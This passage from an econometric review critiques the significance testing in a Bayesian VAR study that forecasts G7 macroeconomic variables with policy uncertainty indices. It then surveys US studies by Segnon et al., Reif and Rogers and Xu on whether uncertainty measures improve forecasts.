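The interest rate and inflation errors follow opposite patterns that are not visible in the mean ranks. SZBVARx missed the interest rate by 2.7 to 4.0 points outside Japan at 24 months, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 at 12 months. The 24-month forecasts start in March 2022, when most of the rate rises were still to come, and the 12-month forecasts start a year later, when most were over. A model that stays close to the latest value would therefore do badly at 24 months and well at 12. Inflation showed the reverse pattern. In the United Kingdom, SZBVARx had the largest 12-month inflation error of all 15 models (4.22 points), probably because it kept inflation near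 its high starting level while prices were slowing. A no-change forecast would probably show both patterns, so its absence from the comparison matters a great deal here.

The paper counts two models as significantly different if their mean ranks are more than 5.34 apart. By that standard, SZBVARx is not significantly different from the runner-up for the interest rate, CatBoostx, which has a mean rank of 5.79. For oil, SZBVARx and the neural network NBEATSx tie with a mean rank of 2.00. The threshold also assumes 14 independent results, but there are hardly two for oil because all seven countries share one oil price and the two test periods overlap.

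### What the significance tests can show

Sengupta and colleagues then apply a multivariate version of the Diebold-Mariano test, which gives one p-value for the five variables together. The table also shows how many of the five variables had a lower RMSE under SZBVARx than under VARx.

| Country | 12 months: p against VARx | Variables better | 24 months: p against VARx | Variables better | 12 months: p against CatBoostx | 24 months: p against CatBoostx |
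|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.446 | 3 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| United States | 0.073 | 4 | 0.010 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| France | 0.464 | 4 | 0.019 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Germany | 0.114 | 3 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Japan | 0.031 | 1 | 0.044 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| United Kingdom | 0.004 | 4 | 0.011 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.073 |
| Italy | 0.123 | 4 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.606 | 0.378 |

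At the 10 percent level, the test rejects equal accuracy between SZBVARx and VARx in three countries at 12 months and in all seven at 24 months. But the test statistic is a quadratic form, which grows when either model is better, so a small p-value does not show which model is more accurate. For Japan at 12 months, for example, the p-value is 0.031, yet VARx had lower errors for unemployment, the exchange rate and oil, and SZBVARx had a lower error only for inflation. At 24 months, the paper counts Japan as a win for SZBVARx, but VARx was better on three of the five variables.

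The p-values are also too small, because the errors along a single forecast path are strongly correlated. If one model's oil forecast is 15 dollars too high in month 10, it will be about as far off in month 11. The test uses a lag length of one, which allows for correlation only between neighbouring months. If the monthly loss differences have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, the 24 months carry about as much information as two independent observations. Even with no other source of error, a one-lag test at the nominal 10 percent level would then reject about 43 percent of the time when the two models are equally good.

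The same problems affect the Giacomini-White tests, which also compare average losses but allow for the error in estimating each model's coefficients. Of the 140 tests (seven countries, five variables, two horizons, two rivals), 101 are significant at the 10 percent level, which the paper presents as evidence of "SZBVARx's forecasting edge". Against VARx at 24 months, the test rejects equal accuracy in 27 of 35 cases, but SZBVARx had the lower RMSE in only 25. At least two of those rejections therefore favour VARx, unless the loss in the test orders the models differently from the RMSE. Inflation has the lowest share of significant results (16 of 28), and unemployment and the interest rate have the highest (22 of 28 each). The interest rate count includes 24-month cases in which CatBoostx clearly forecast better than SZBVARx, such as those for the United Kingdom and Italy.

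The paper adds Murphy diagrams, which compare two models under many loss functions. Each loss function has a threshold $\theta$ and penalises a forecast only when $\theta$ lies between the forecast and the outcome. Squared error is four times the sum of these penalties over all thresholds, so a model with lower penalties at every threshold must also have a lower RMSE. For US unemployment, the paper reports that SZBVARx has lower penalties at thresholds from about 3.5 to 7 percent. VARx had the lower RMSE for that series at both horizons, so this result can only apply to the comparison with CatBoostx.

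With the code, it would take little work to make the missing comparison by rerunning the 14 models without the four indices and from many forecast origins, and adding the no-change forecast. The policy uncertainty series for Italy and the United Kingdom are worth checking against the public files first, because their summary statistics are identical and four of the 14 models are affected.

### Policy uncertainty in a two-variable model

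Other researchers have tested uncertainty measures more directly, mostly on US data. Their results depend a good deal on what the model already contains.

In *Forecasting US GNP Growth*, Segnon, Gupta and colleagues (2017) forecast quarterly growth from 1919 to 2014, up to eight quarters ahead, re-estimating each model on a rolling window of 77 quarters. Two models use only past growth, and eight add a historical version of the policy uncertainty index. The researchers conclude that the index improves the forecasts. The RMSEs of three models are below, with growth in percent per quarter.

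| Model | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive moving average, growth only | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| BVAR with policy uncertainty | 2.61 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| BVAR with the term spread | 2.65 | 3.00 | 2.89 |

The BVAR with policy uncertainty is no better than the growth-only model one quarter ahead, but 3 to 4 percent better at longer horizons. This small gain may not come from the index, because the two models also differ in their equations and in how much they shrink their coefficients. A Bayesian autoregression of growth with the same prior would be a cleaner comparison for the BVAR.

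The largest gain comes from a model whose coefficients drift over time and switch between two regimes. Its one-quarter RMSE with policy uncertainty is 2.18. Replacing policy uncertainty with another predictor raises the error to 2.79 with the term spread, 2.99 with a historical volatility index and 5.34 with geopolitical risk. Three of the four predictors therefore leave this model less accurate than the growth-only benchmark. This suggests that the model is fragile, so its gain with policy uncertainty deserves caution. Two of the other flexible models failed altogether. The RMSE of the smooth-transition VAR reached 302 at eight quarters, for a series with a standard deviation of about 3.

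The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. The drifting-coefficient model had the worst log predictive density of the ten models at the one-quarter horizon. In the Bayesian VAR with stochastic volatility, policy uncertainty gave the worst one-quarter density forecasts of the four predictors, though all four did better than the growth-only model.

### The same Bayesian VAR with and without uncertainty

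*Macroeconomic uncertainty and forecasting macroeconomic aggregates* (Reif, 2020) comes closest to the test described at the start of this section. The baseline is a BVAR with four lags for 11 quarterly US series. It uses a random-walk prior for the non-stationary series and dummy observations like those of Sims and Zha. A second version adds the macroeconomic uncertainty index of Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng, recalculated at each forecast origin so that it uses no later observations. The index is endogenous, so the model forecasts it along with the other variables. Reif makes 50 forecasts at each horizon from one to four quarters, starting in late 2004.

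A third version is a threshold VAR, which switches between two complete sets of coefficients and error variances when uncertainty crosses an estimated level. The table shows each model's score divided by that of the BVAR without uncertainty, so a ratio below 1 means including uncertainty improved the forecasts.

| Series | Linear, RMSE: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Linear, CRPS: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Threshold, CRPS: 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
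|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.60 | 4.24 |
| Output growth | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 3.03 |
| Investment growth | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 3.12 |
| Consumption growth | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

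Adding the uncertainty indices to the linear model hardly changes the point forecasts. Across six series and four horizons, the only significant improvement is a 10 percent lower RMSE for the federal funds rate one quarter ahead, and its forecasts a year ahead are 14 percent worse. The density forecasts improve more, especially for unemployment, where the CRPS falls by about 10 percent at every horizon. Since the RMSE for unemployment barely changes, the improvement must come mostly from the width and shape of the distribution. This fits the evidence on oil prices in the previous section, where financial uncertainty was related more to the lower tail than to the centre.

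The threshold model improves the one-quarter-ahead density forecasts for four of the six series and lowers the RMSE for unemployment by 6 percent and for the federal funds rate by 14 percent. But its year-ahead forecasts are much worse for inflation, output, investment and consumption. Reif finds that the two regimes have similar lag coefficients and differ mainly in the size of their shocks. The threshold model's advantage therefore comes largely from widening the forecast distribution in turbulent quarters, which stochastic volatility does without an uncertainty index. Reif's main comparison does not include a BVAR with stochastic volatility, so it does not show whether the index adds anything beyond that.

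Some of the gains in density scores may also come from the baseline's poor calibration. A calibrated normal forecast would have a CRPS of about 0.56 times its RMSE. For output growth one quarter ahead, the baseline has an RMSE of 2.35, which implies a CRPS of about 1.3, but its actual CRPS is 3.55. Its distribution must be far too wide, as Reif's calibration checks also show, so a model could score better just by having narrower distributions. For unemployment one quarter ahead, the baseline has an RMSE of 0.22 and a CRPS of 0.15, which is close to the expected ratio, so the 11 percent gain there is more believable.

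The gains come mainly from 2008 to 2012, when uncertainty was high. In calmer years, the linear model with uncertainty predicted unemployment about as well as the baseline, and the threshold model did worse. The average gain over the sample therefore depends heavily on the one great recession it contains. Using financial instead of macroeconomic uncertainty made little difference.

These results come from a US model with horizons up to a year and an uncertainty measure that uses no newspaper counts. They suggest that a G7 forecaster should look for gains in the forecast intervals and at short horizons. SZBVARx, however, has a single $\Sigma$ for all months and was tuned for point forecasts one and two years ahead.

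### Newspaper indices against a data-rich model

Rogers and Xu (2019), in *How Well Does Economic Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?*, set a harder test. Their baseline model forecasts each of 128 monthly US series from its own lags and a few common factors that summarise a large panel of macroeconomic and financial data. They add one uncertainty measure at a time and forecast 1, 3 and 12 months ahead, with a separate regression for each horizon. The table gives the number of series for which the added measure is significant at the 10 percent level in the Clark-West test. A useless measure would pass for about 13 series by chance. Two of the measures, macroeconomic and financial uncertainty, are based on the Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng approach. Rogers and Xu computed each of these twice, once from today's data and once from the data available at each date. For comparison, they include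 the excess bond premium, the part of corporate bond spreads that default risk does not explain.

| Measure added | 2000–2018: 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 2008–2018: 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uncertainty (EPU) | 35 | 44 | 45 | 35 | 21 | 35 |
| Monetary policy uncertainty (MPU) | 26 | 14 | 25 | 17 | 11 | 21 |
| VIX | 38 | 29 | 28 | 37 | 27 | 37 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, today's data | 56 | 54 | 35 | 51 | 56 | 37 |
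| Macroeconomic uncertainty, real time | – | – | – | 27 | 41 | 25 |
| Financial uncertainty, today's data | 34 | 43 | 20 | 41 | 60 | 50 |
| Financial uncertainty, real time | – | – | – | 30 | 32 | 45 |
| Excess bond premium | 48 | 45 | 50 | 46 | 41 | 48 |

Policy uncertainty helps to predict about a third of the series a year ahead in the longer sample, well above the share expected by chance. Monetary policy uncertainty is a weak predictor, and three months ahead it helps with about as many series as an index with no predictive value would. Both indices are in the G7 model. Because many of the 128 series move together, an index can appear to help predict dozens of them by chance. The Clark-West correction also means that a series can be counted as improved even if its actual forecasts got no better. The table does not show how large the gains were.

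The most important result is the difference between real-time data and today's data. Macroeconomic uncertainty looks like the best measure when computed from today's data, but its one-month count falls from 51 to 27 when the researchers use only the information available at the time. The measure computed today peaks almost 80 percent above its January 2000 level, while the real-time version peaks only about 40 percent above it. Much of the uncertainty that now seems to have preceded the financial crisis did not show up in the data available beforehand. Newspaper indices have an advantage here because they are close to real-time measures, apart from the small revisions described earlier.

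The results also depend on which version of the data the model has to predict. Rogers and Xu repeated the exercise with the first-published values of 105 series, forecasting from late 2009 to mid-2018. Policy uncertainty then improved the forecasts of 15 series one month ahead and 46 a year ahead, and monetary policy uncertainty improved 27 and 20. They also estimated how policy uncertainty relates to the distribution of next quarter's GDP growth. For growth as first published, a rise in the index went with significantly lower growth at every percentile they examined, with coefficients of −0.99 at the tenth and −0.40 at the ninetieth. For growth as later revised, the coefficient at the tenth percentile was −0.21 and not significant. The difference may arise because newspapers and first estimates draw on the same early information, which later revisions partly overturn. These regressions describe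 the sample they were fitted to, so they are weaker evidence than the forecasts.

Uncertainty indices have the most difficulty improving forecasts that already account for credit conditions. When Rogers and Xu add each uncertainty measure to regressions that include the excess bond premium and a broad index of financial conditions, policy uncertainty has no significant effect on employment, unemployment or manufacturing output at any horizon. Monetary policy uncertainty is significant in only one of the nine cases. Only macroeconomic uncertainty, computed from today's data, consistently adds predictive power. The VIX has the wrong sign in most of these regressions, so that higher volatility predicts higher employment.

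The G7 model contains no credit spread or other measure of financial conditions, so its newspaper indices, especially equity market volatility, may partly stand in for them. If so, any improvement from adding the indices to the five-variable BVAR would partly reflect financial conditions rather than uncertainty. To find out whether uncertainty itself matters, a forecaster would have to add a credit spread for each country to the versions with and without the indices and compare them again.
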